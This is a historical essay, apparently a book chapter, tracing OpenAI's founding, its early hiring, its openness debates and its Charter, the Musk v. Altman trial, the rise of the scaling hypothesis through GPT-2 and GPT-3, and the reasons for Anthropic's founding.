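By November the plan included a rule that the board must consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". In an email reprinted in OpenAI (2024), *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Altman said that the bylaws would contain this rule and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to it. Neither the email nor Musk's reply shows whether the final contracts did so, but the idea of addressing the founders' fear in employment contracts predates the first hire.

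### How much AI the founders had done

All four main founders had some familiarity with computing, but only Ilya Sutskever was an AI researcher. He had helped create AlexNet as a student of Geoffrey Hinton and then worked on machine translation at Google.

Altman had spent time in Stanford's AI laboratory as an undergraduate, about ten years before his posts. He wrote that he had learned there how often programs reach their goal in ways nobody predicted, which is a small piece of first-hand evidence. Musk had invested in DeepMind and ran companies that used AI, but nothing in the emails suggests that he had done any AI research.

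Greg Brockman, inspired by an Alan Turing essay, wrote a chatbot during a gap year after school. He gave it up because it could talk convincingly about little except the weather, and he later became chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. On his blog, he recalls a dinner in August 2015 at which Musk and Altman already had "a crisp vision of building safe AI", and says he wanted to contribute however he could. He also admits he made little progress towards learning machine learning in OpenAI's first three years. In January 2018, before he had learned it, he told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might come within ten years.

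The founders judged the technology differently, as an exchange between Musk and Sutskever in February 2016 shows. Musk was surprised that researchers were taking so long to get machines to understand concepts, since it didn't "sound super hard". He thought DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever replied that several other problems were also unsolved, including learning without labelled examples and carrying knowledge from one task to another, and that the field was doing "pretty badly with language". He said AI was out of reach because researchers lacked key ideas, and that large computers were less important.

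So Sutskever, the founder with the most experience, was the more cautious about how near AGI was, but he then changed his mind. In a July 2017 email, he gave hardware a much larger role and thought that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He had spent the intervening months running experiments, and that work seems to have changed his view. However, he also asked Musk in the email for help raising a great deal of money, which gave him a reason to sound optimistic. His earliest email in the collection dates from January 2016, so we can't tell from the emails when he first came to expect AGI or to fear it.

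### Recruiting the first researchers

Brockman asked Yoshua Bengio for advice and drew up a list of the best AI researchers. Several of the candidates met in Napa, California, and talked about AGI, according to *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024). Anyone who found the subject ridiculous could easily have left then. But Brockman's list started from research ability, and in December 2015 Musk advised the new team to look for brilliant people, including students who had not finished their degrees, without suggesting that they ask what candidates believed about AI.

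In its launch announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) named seven founding members besides Sutskever and Brockman. Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba were young machine-learning researchers, and Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata were engineers. Neither the announcement nor the published emails connect any of the seven with effective altruism, the rationalist community or earlier work on AI safety. They may still have held such views, but the lack of recorded ties suggests that OpenAI's first technical staff came mainly through deep learning and Silicon Valley, while the safety community influenced the founders through books, advice and, later, money.

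The announcement said, without giving a date, that AI might one day match people at virtually every intellectual task, and that it was hard to imagine how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". It promised that researchers could publish, that any patents would be open to the world and that the laboratory would answer to no shareholders. The donors, who included Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first backer, had committed $1 billion. Musk had insisted on that figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's spending, and he promised to cover any shortfall. According to OpenAI's account, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), Musk's gifts to the non-profit came to under $45 million in the end, while other donors gave over $90 million.

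Three days before the launch, Musk's draft of the announcement warned that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published version warned instead that "the work is difficult". On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers", and he proposed raising salaries at once. OpenAI had offered each member of the founding team $175,000 a year. The day after the launch it added $100,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Brockman set out the competition in an email to Musk in February 2016, which is in the email archives:

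| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 in total, from DeepMind | $275,000 plus Y Combinator stock |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million, a verbal offer from Facebook | $275,000 plus Y Combinator stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 plus $600,000 in stock, at Google | $275,000 plus Y Combinator stock |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock | $175,000 plus a target bonus of $125,000 |

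Schulman gave up little or no pay by choosing OpenAI, but Zaremba gave up a great deal, so pay alone can't explain why he joined. Low pay can select for people who care about the mission, because they are more willing to accept it, but it can also select for people who want to work with Sutskever or publish freely. Altman thought that all of the founding team were "motivated by the mission", but he was writing to the man funding OpenAI and had a reason to say so. Goodfellow joined but was back at Google by January 2018, and Brockman wrote that month that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only" over pay.

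### The dispute over openness

Some of the first critics of the launch shared the founders' fear of advanced AI. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, one of the best-known writers in the rationalist community, imagined intellectual and financial elites sending every household in the world instructions for an atomic device that would destroy half the planet if the builder made a mistake. If advanced AI is like that, he argued, sharing it widely is the worst possible policy. The founders chiefly feared that one group would have all the power, while Alexander worried more that a careless group might build a machine nobody could control.

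An unnamed correspondent sent the essay to Musk on 2 January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within the hour that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and Musk answered, "Yup". Sutskever accepted that if AI went from human level to far beyond it very quickly, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then open publication would help someone unscrupulous. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

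So three weeks after promising openness, two of the founders saw it as temporary and partly as a way to attract staff. Researchers who came because they believed in open science did not necessarily choose OpenAI for its views on AGI. The reservation about openness did not stay private for long. In March, Brockman proposed telling a fact-checker from Wired that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved the wording.

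### Open Philanthropy's grant

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, was a foundation that grew out of GiveWell. Karnofsky was its executive director and Moskovitz its main donor. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, the largest it had recommended for work on AI risk. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems do what people intend.

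OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had replied with the larger proposal. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because it thought keeping some breakthroughs secret might be safer. By 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement, and OpenAI's mission page said that OpenAI expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

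The foundation's main argument was that the money would give it influence. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, a laboratory at the forefront would matter far more than an organisation that only studied the risks, and a seat on the laboratory's board would be worth more than the research the money paid for. It named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two companies most clearly at the forefront, based largely on the views of its technical advisers.

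Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI, so they were advising a foundation that was deciding whether to fund their employer. The foundation disclosed their jobs, and also that both men lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It didn't specify on the grant page which advisers it relied on when it judged OpenAI's importance. The disclosure is the best evidence from the period of how the safety community reached OpenAI's staff. By March 2017, OpenAI employed researchers who already had close ties to effective altruism, though nobody in the founding group is on record as having had such ties.

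### Who would control AGI

Musk's fear of DeepMind grew after OpenAI launched. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote in February 2016, blaming what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wanted to pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat leading players at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that the win was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. The founders had already concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy, and they began to negotiate over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive, and said he would "unequivocally have initial control".

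Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted Musk's terms, but on 20 September they wrote to him and Altman that they had made a mistake. They said that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that Musk's terms would let him become the dictator he feared Hassabis might be. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They also admitted that the prospect of money within two or three years had made them careless about control, and compared this to AI experts who ignore safety because "they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". People at a company rarely describe how incentives have affected their own thinking. The letter also suggests that both men expected to build AGI, since otherwise they had little reason to risk losing their main donor over who would control it.

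Musk ended the talks the same day. Two days later Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, told him that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the for-profit plan and had possibly offered more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. In January 2018 Altman told Musk that members of OpenAI's safety team had many concerns about a separate plan to raise money by selling a digital currency. Musk also opposed the plan, saying it would destroy the organisation's credibility, and OpenAI dropped it.

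Brockman tried one last time to keep Musk that month. He wrote that OpenAI should put more effort into safety because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that it was on course to solve the problem, at least in outline, within three years. Musk thought only a merger with his car company, Tesla, would give OpenAI a chance against Google, and left the board in February.

In April 2018, after a conversation with Altman, Zilis told Musk that the rapid improvement of OpenAI's Dota program was making people there worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. She gave no numbers and was reporting second-hand. Still, it is an example of exposure to the lab's own results changing its staff's views, though these people had already chosen to work at a company that expected AGI.

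### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, after Altman sent Musk a draft and Musk replied that it sounded fine. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In it, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees, to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and not to help anyone use AGI to concentrate power unduly. OpenAI also expects to publish less of its research as concerns about safety and security grow.

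The charter's most unusual promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise addresses the problem of a race, which Altman's email of May 2015 had passed over, but OpenAI decides which rivals qualify, so it could easily avoid keeping the promise. The charter also says that advocating safety is not enough and that OpenAI must be at the forefront of AI's capabilities. Anyone who thought that nobody should build AGI yet would find that hard to accept.

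The Charter calls the timeline to AGI uncertain. It binds the organisation and does not require employees to profess a belief. But in March 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit arm with a limit on investors' returns, Altman's draft announcement stated that all employees and investors signed agreements putting the Charter first, even at the expense of their own financial stake. The Charter probably also discouraged people who thought AGI impossible from applying, since they could read it and most of its promises would make little sense to them.

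OpenAI has kept more of its founders' ambition than of their wording. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed "safely" from the statement when it restructured as a for-profit business.

### Musk v. Altman

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk argued that Altman "stole a charity", while OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "a case of sour grapes" and said Musk sued only after ChatGPT succeeded, according to Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

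The emails of May and June 2015 are the most useful documents for Musk's side, because they propose a non-profit that would hold the technology for the world. Other critics of the restructuring rely on them too. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the May email as evidence that the founders wanted to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI development. This goes well beyond what the email says. Altman's stated objection was to Google building AGI first, and he wanted start-up-like pay for the staff.

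OpenAI cites later emails, including one from November 2015 in which Musk wrote that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would "probably" be better. In September 2017 his wealth manager registered a for-profit company for the purpose. These documents show that Musk had no objection in principle to a for-profit OpenAI, but not that he agreed to one without him. That same month he stopped funding the founders until they committed to stay, because he did not want to be paying for their start-up.

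The two sides' documents agree on the founders' beliefs. Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever discussed AGI and its dangers privately with each other for years before OpenAI had a product to sell, so it is hard to argue that they invented the danger for publicity. But each also stood to gain money, status or control from being the one to deal with it.

On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not weigh these arguments. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that if he had sued in time, the court would have decided whether the founders misused his donations and broke their promises to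 him.

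## The belief in scaling and its first tests, 2012 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI's researchers trained bigger and bigger language models to check whether larger networks kept getting better. The belief in scaling was the first of the early labs' beliefs to face a serious test. OpenAI's founders could not check whether AGI would be dangerous, because nobody had built one.

### What the hypothesis claims

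The easily measured part of the scaling hypothesis is that a network's prediction errors will shrink steadily as it grows and gets more data and computing power. The bolder part is that smaller errors will bring abilities nobody programmed, such as arithmetic or translation, and will keep bringing them without a fundamentally new method.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen described two versions of the belief in scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). On the strong version, once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. On the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each function of the brain, and each algorithm will need a lot of computing power. Shane Legg's 2009 forecast, which left the algorithms as the open question, fits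 the weak version.

So Legg expected AGI soon without believing in strong scaling. Someone else could believe in strong scaling and still expect AGI late, because the money, chips or training text might run out first. Neither belief implies that AGI is dangerous, and a person can fear AGI without expecting it soon or believing in strong scaling, as Altman seems to have done in early 2015.

The argument for scaling up language models starts from how much a reader has to know to guess the next word. Dario Amodei gave examples in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. To continue "two plus two equals", a model needs arithmetic. To continue a story in which Mary leaves something in a room and Chuck removes it without her seeing, a model has to keep track of what Mary knows. Gwern adds that the hardest knowledge barely changes the average error. The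 error of a model that picks "he" or "she" at random is less than 0.02 bits per character higher than that of a model that always picks correctly.

Even so, Gwern did not find this argument convincing before GPT-3, because it felt like a magic trick. A perfect predictor would have to understand the text, but a real network might need more text than exists, or might use all its capacity to memorise facts.

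### Where the believers got it

Before 2012 most researchers doubted that large datasets would help much. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, recalled, "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data" (Understanding AI, *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*). AlexNet, which Ilya Sutskever had helped create, then cut the error rate on ImageNet to 15%, compared with about 26% for conventional methods, according to Manning's *The AlexNet Moment*. A program made an error when the right label was not among its five best guesses.

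Sutskever's conviction predates AlexNet, which was therefore partly a test of something he already believed. In an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ilya Sutskever*, he dated the conviction to about 2010, when he thought "this is it" after James Martens, a fellow student, trained a deep network from scratch without the preparatory stage that everyone had thought necessary.

He also argued from biology while at Google, in O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. People recognise things very quickly although their neurons are slow. If a neuron fires about a hundred times a second and recognising a face takes a tenth of a second, the brain has time for only about ten steps in a row. A large enough network about ten layers deep should then be able to do the same. In a 2015 talk, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, he said it was "very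 hard to imagine what kind of things it cannot do".

Yet in his emails to Musk in early 2016, he still treated missing ideas as more important than large computers, and he changed the emphasis only in July 2017. So he apparently believed in large networks well before he believed that size would be enough.

Amodei changed his mind more slowly and has described the change in more detail. By 2005 he had read Kurzweil, whose book had prompted Legg's forecast, and some of Yudkowsky's early writing. Unlike Legg, he concluded that the AI of the day was "not anywhere close". AlexNet persuaded him that something had started to work, and he joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese search company Baidu, where his task was to build the best speech recogniser he could.

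There he tried what he calls the simplest experiments. He added layers, trained for longer and supplied more data, and the results improved in a very regular way. He was new to the field and assumed that the pattern held only for speech. Just before OpenAI started, Sutskever told him, "The models, they just want to learn," and he began to think the pattern was general. From 2014 to 2017 he looked for it elsewhere, including in Dota and robotics, and kept finding it. He told Patel that GPT-1 finally convinced him about language. This language model, by his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford, needed only a little extra training to do quite different tasks.

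Amodei put the idea into an internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described in a second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei* (2026). He had argued that clever new techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter much. They are the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. Such objectives include predicting the next word and pursuing a goal by reinforcement learning.

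He dates the document to 2017, but also says he wrote it just after GPT-1 came out, which points to mid-2018. Both dates are before GPT-2. He says he still holds the hypothesis and has seen very little that contradicts it. This is less impressive because the list is so broad that the document would still be right if better data turned out to matter more than bigger models, or a new training objective more than either.

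He was also less certain than the title suggests. He told Patel that in 2019 scaling was "a 50/50 thing", and he claimed only that it was much more likely to work than other people thought. By 2026 he gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a related view from the history of AI research in his short essay "The Bitter Lesson," published in March 2019. He argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, until general methods that could use more computing power overtook those programs. Amodei calls this "basically the same" as his own hypothesis, but Sutton's history shows which kind of method tends to win, not that researchers already have the right one. Patel, who has also interviewed Sutton,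 reports that Sutton is unconvinced by language models. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects that a machine with the core of human learning wouldn't need so much data or so many purpose-built training exercises. Amodei agrees that the gap in data is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words and people see far fewer, but he guesses that it won't matter.

Amodei's belief in scaling is the best example of exposure among the founders of the three labs. It followed his own experiments, changed over several years, and reversed an earlier opinion. This is his own account, given years later, so he may misremember parts of it. Sutskever based his view on both experiments and an argument about brains, while Sutton drew his from a long career of seeing other researchers' preferred methods fall behind.

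### The scaling laws

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) expressed the hunch about scaling as equations. Jared Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who was also working with OpenAI. Four of the paper's ten authors, including Kaplan and Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. They scored each model by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Researchers often convert loss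 to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always divided its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10.

When neither data nor training time holds the model back, the loss depends on its number of parameters, N, as follows:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076

For 1.5 billion parameters this gives a loss of 2.30, or a perplexity of about 10. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, which lowers the loss to 1.93 and the perplexity to about 7. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 16%, whatever the starting size.

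| Growth in model size | Fall in loss |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 5% |
| 10 times | 16% |
| 100 times | 30% |
| About 9,000 times | 50% |

These are steeply diminishing returns, and a sceptic could fairly read the table as an argument against scaling. But OpenAI's researchers were impressed by how regular the results were. The loss followed a similar curve for data and for computing power, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered, since varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. A laboratory could thus estimate what an expensive model would achieve before paying for it, and could use that estimate when raising the money.

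"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that it had no solid theory of why the laws held. It said that the curves must flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and that two of its own equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters. It also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks.

Amodei later said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders were "among the first to recognize" scaling in 2019 and 2020. They were early, but researchers at Baidu, his former employer, had published similar curves in 2017. Kaplan and colleagues cite that work as perhaps the closest to their own.

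### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. GPT-1 had learned mostly from fiction, and getting better at fiction did little to improve its other abilities. For GPT-2 the researchers collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Amodei told Patel that broad abilities began to appear with this wider range of text. Given a list of house prices and floor areas, the model would continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude statistical regression that nobody had taught it.

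In January 2020, the month the scaling laws were published, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in "GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence" that GPT-2 wrote fluently without understanding what it wrote about, and that more text would not fix this. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Amodei wanted to train the next model on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale, and that many OpenAI researchers doubted it would work.

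The next model, GPT-3, came out in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. It used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, or about 3 × 10^23 operations. Kaplan and colleagues had published a formula for loss against computing power four months earlier. Entering GPT-3's figure gives:

(3.1 × 10^8 ÷ 3,640)^0.050 ≈ 1.76

The curve that OpenAI later fitted to the GPT-3 models gives 1.73. The two formulas come from somewhat different collections of text, so the match is looser than it looks, but the forecast reached far beyond the models behind it and held up. (*The Scaling Hypothesis* has GPT-3 halving GPT-2's loss. That compares a figure in bits with one in natural-logarithm units, and in a common unit the loss fell by about a quarter.)

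GPT-3's loss mattered less than its new ability to pick up a task from a few examples supplied by the user. It could often do tasks it had never been trained for, such as unscrambling anagrams. Gwern had expected returns to diminish sharply by 100 billion parameters, and wrote of the long-standing believers in scaling, "I was wrong and they were right." But Gwern knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction that this ability would appear at this size. The scaling laws predicted the loss, and the believers had expected abilities of some kind to follow.

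Amodei was also surprised by how long models kept improving as they grew larger. He told Patel that GPT-3 had seemed to capture the essence of language, so he had wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would now help more than increasing size further.

### What a lower loss leaves open

Researchers cannot tell from a lower loss which abilities a model will have. Amodei compares the loss to the climate and a particular skill to the weather on a given day. A model can seem to learn arithmetic suddenly, for instance, although the probability it gives to the right answer may have been rising for a long time, from one in a million to one in a thousand.

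Among later models, differences in ability do not always match differences in loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of figures from Anthropic, reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The loss comes from the first stage of training, on text, so it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

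Inferring from a lower loss that a powerful model is dangerous takes even more assumptions, for example that it will pursue goals its makers did not intend, or that people will use it to do harm. GPT-3's loss curve supports neither. Amodei said in 2023 that good values were "not guaranteed to emerge with scale", because predicting text teaches a model facts about the world but does not settle what it should value. People who learned to fear AGI from Bostrom's book in 2014 had no more evidence in 2020 that AGI would be hostile, but they had good reason to expect it sooner, and so to expect less time to find out whether it would be.

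### Revisions since 2020

Part of the advice Kaplan and colleagues gave in 2020 was wrong. They had recommended that a laboratory with ten times the computing power build a model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, says this conclusion led to very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow at the same rate, so that ten times the computing power calls for a little over three times as much of each. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with 280 billion for DeepMind's earlier Gopher, and was trained on more than four times as much text. It used the same computing power as Gopher and performed better. By that standard GPT-3 had been much too large for its data. The finding changed how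 laboratories should divide computing power between size and data, but it left the scaling hypothesis in place, since they could now get more from each increase in computing power.

Jared Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which is a harder problem for the hypothesis. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*. Training these models still took up to about 300 times as many operations as training GPT-3, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

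His statement is strong evidence against the version of the hypothesis in which size alone drives progress. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's list, which includes the quality of data and the choice of objective. Data seems to account for much of the gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the published training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26.

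The gains from better algorithms and from scale are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithmic improvements do little for small models but a lot for large ones. A lab that had never scaled up would have had little use for them and might not have noticed that they worked.

People at the labs now disagree about how much of the old belief survives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, restated it almost unchanged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the losses he published for OpenAI's models have fallen about seven times faster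 since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, had moved away from the old belief by November 2025, when he told an interviewer that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that he expected an age of research to follow (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

### Converts and believers

Some people came to believe in scaling because of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hao reports that many people at OpenAI doubted that language was a route to general abilities until GPT-2 made them reconsider. Selection can't explain this change, because they already worked there. The change also followed a particular result, as we would expect if exposure caused it.

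Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and, in Hao's account, circulated a memo he had brought with him, which argued for scaling up language models. In 2020 Gwern still judged, mostly from what the labs had built and what researchers posted on Twitter, that DeepMind and Google Brain did not believe in scaling as OpenAI did. GPT-3's published results seem to have influenced DeepMind more than the memo. According to Hao, they led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and within two years its researchers were correcting OpenAI's scaling laws.

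Someone who came to believe in scaling while working for one employer can look as if the next selected them for that belief. Amodei formed much of his view at Baidu, so he was already partly persuaded when he joined OpenAI in 2016. Kaplan's case is less clear. His work with OpenAI appeared less than a year after GPT-2, but nothing in the scaling-laws paper shows what he believed when he began.

Two researchers who joined OpenAI after GPT-3 were clearly worried about AI before it came out. One was Jan Leike, who did his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, as Legg had, and then worked on AI safety at DeepMind. In 2017 he, Amodei and Paul Christiano published a method for training AI systems from human preferences. He moved to OpenAI in January 2021, about eight months after GPT-3, to lead its alignment work.

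Daniel Kokotajlo had been writing about how AI might take over since at least 2019, before GPT-3. In August 2021 he drew on GPT-3's success in "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast on LessWrong that begins with larger models making GPT-3 obsolete. He joined OpenAI in 2022.

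## Anthropic, 2020 to 2022: the founders' reasons and the first employees

Jan Leike joined OpenAI in January 2021, just after several of the people behind GPT-3 had left. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. They founded Anthropic that year with five others. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked on the scaling laws, and Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. Chris Olah studied what happens inside neural networks, and Jack Clark, a former journalist, had run OpenAI's policy work. The group celebrated their last day at OpenAI on a video call and held some of Anthropic's first meetings in Daniela Amodei's backyard, according to *The $1.5 Trillion Company That Let ChatGPT Go First* (Singh, 2026).

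Lists of the founders differ slightly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the number as seven, and inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* names the seven people above. Contrary Research adds Ben Mann, who also came from OpenAI.

### Why they left OpenAI

Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had led a group at OpenAI to believe strongly that models would keep improving with more computing power. The group believed just as strongly that computing power alone would not give a model good values, so someone also had to work on safety. He said the people who held both beliefs trusted each other and left to start a company on that basis. In 2024 he told Lex Fridman's podcast that neither OpenAI's deal with Microsoft nor an objection to selling products was the reason they left. He thought it was unproductive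 to argue with someone else's vision when you could carry out your own.

Several former employees told Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Amodei and Sam Altman played a part.

Amodei's conduct at OpenAI fits both accounts. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in the technology publication The Information, he wrote memos on an offline computer and gave colleagues printed copies. While OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share their research, he pushed for reviews of whether findings were too dangerous to share, and made many of his team's Slack channels and much of its code private. He had long worried that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling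 the most powerful AI.

The same profile reports that before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team feared the model might reach the level of AGI, and that this fear delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. GPT-3 turned out to be nowhere near AGI, but the team acted on the fear even when doing so was inconvenient for their employer, which suggests they were sincere.

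The personal conflict probably can't be separated from the concern about safety. If whoever builds AGI first will have enormous power, whether Altman can be trusted is a safety question. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman had raised much the same doubt with him in 2017. But someone who has fallen out with a boss may also find it easy to conclude that the boss is a danger to humanity.

OpenAI's own account of Amodei's departure, published in December 2020, was brief and friendly. The company thanked him for his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and said he had always shared its goal of responsible AI. It said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and that it supported the move. OpenAI mentioned no quarrel, but companies seldom do in such announcements, so we can infer little from the omission. No fuller account from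 OpenAI seems to be on record.

For OpenAI, the departures were attrition, and they took away some of the staff who worried most about AI.

### The argument for building it

Anthropic set out its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which begins with a forecast of AI progress. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and the scaling laws implied that models would improve as it grew. Training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was plenty of room to spend more on larger ones. In 2019 the founders had thought that logical reasoning, or combining text with images, might be a "wall" that stopped progress. By 2023 models had overcome several such obstacles, and most people at Anthropic had become more convinced that AI might match people at most intellectual work within a decade or so.

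Anthropic then gives two reasons for thinking this would be dangerous. First, people may be unable to check the work of a system far more capable than they are, just as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If such a system pursues goals that conflict with theirs, the results could be dire. Second, rapid progress could upset economies and the balance of power between countries, and start races in which companies or governments use systems they have no good reason to trust.

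Someone who believed all of this might well decide to stay away from AI. Anthropic justifies building it by arguing that safety researchers make progress by experiment, and that the experiments need frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge between them. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will also need one to prove it.

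This shows that safety researchers need to use frontier models, but not that they need to build them, since in principle they could study another company's models. Anthropic answers that the work needs an institution that has large models and also puts safety first. Its founders had evidently decided that OpenAI was not such an institution.

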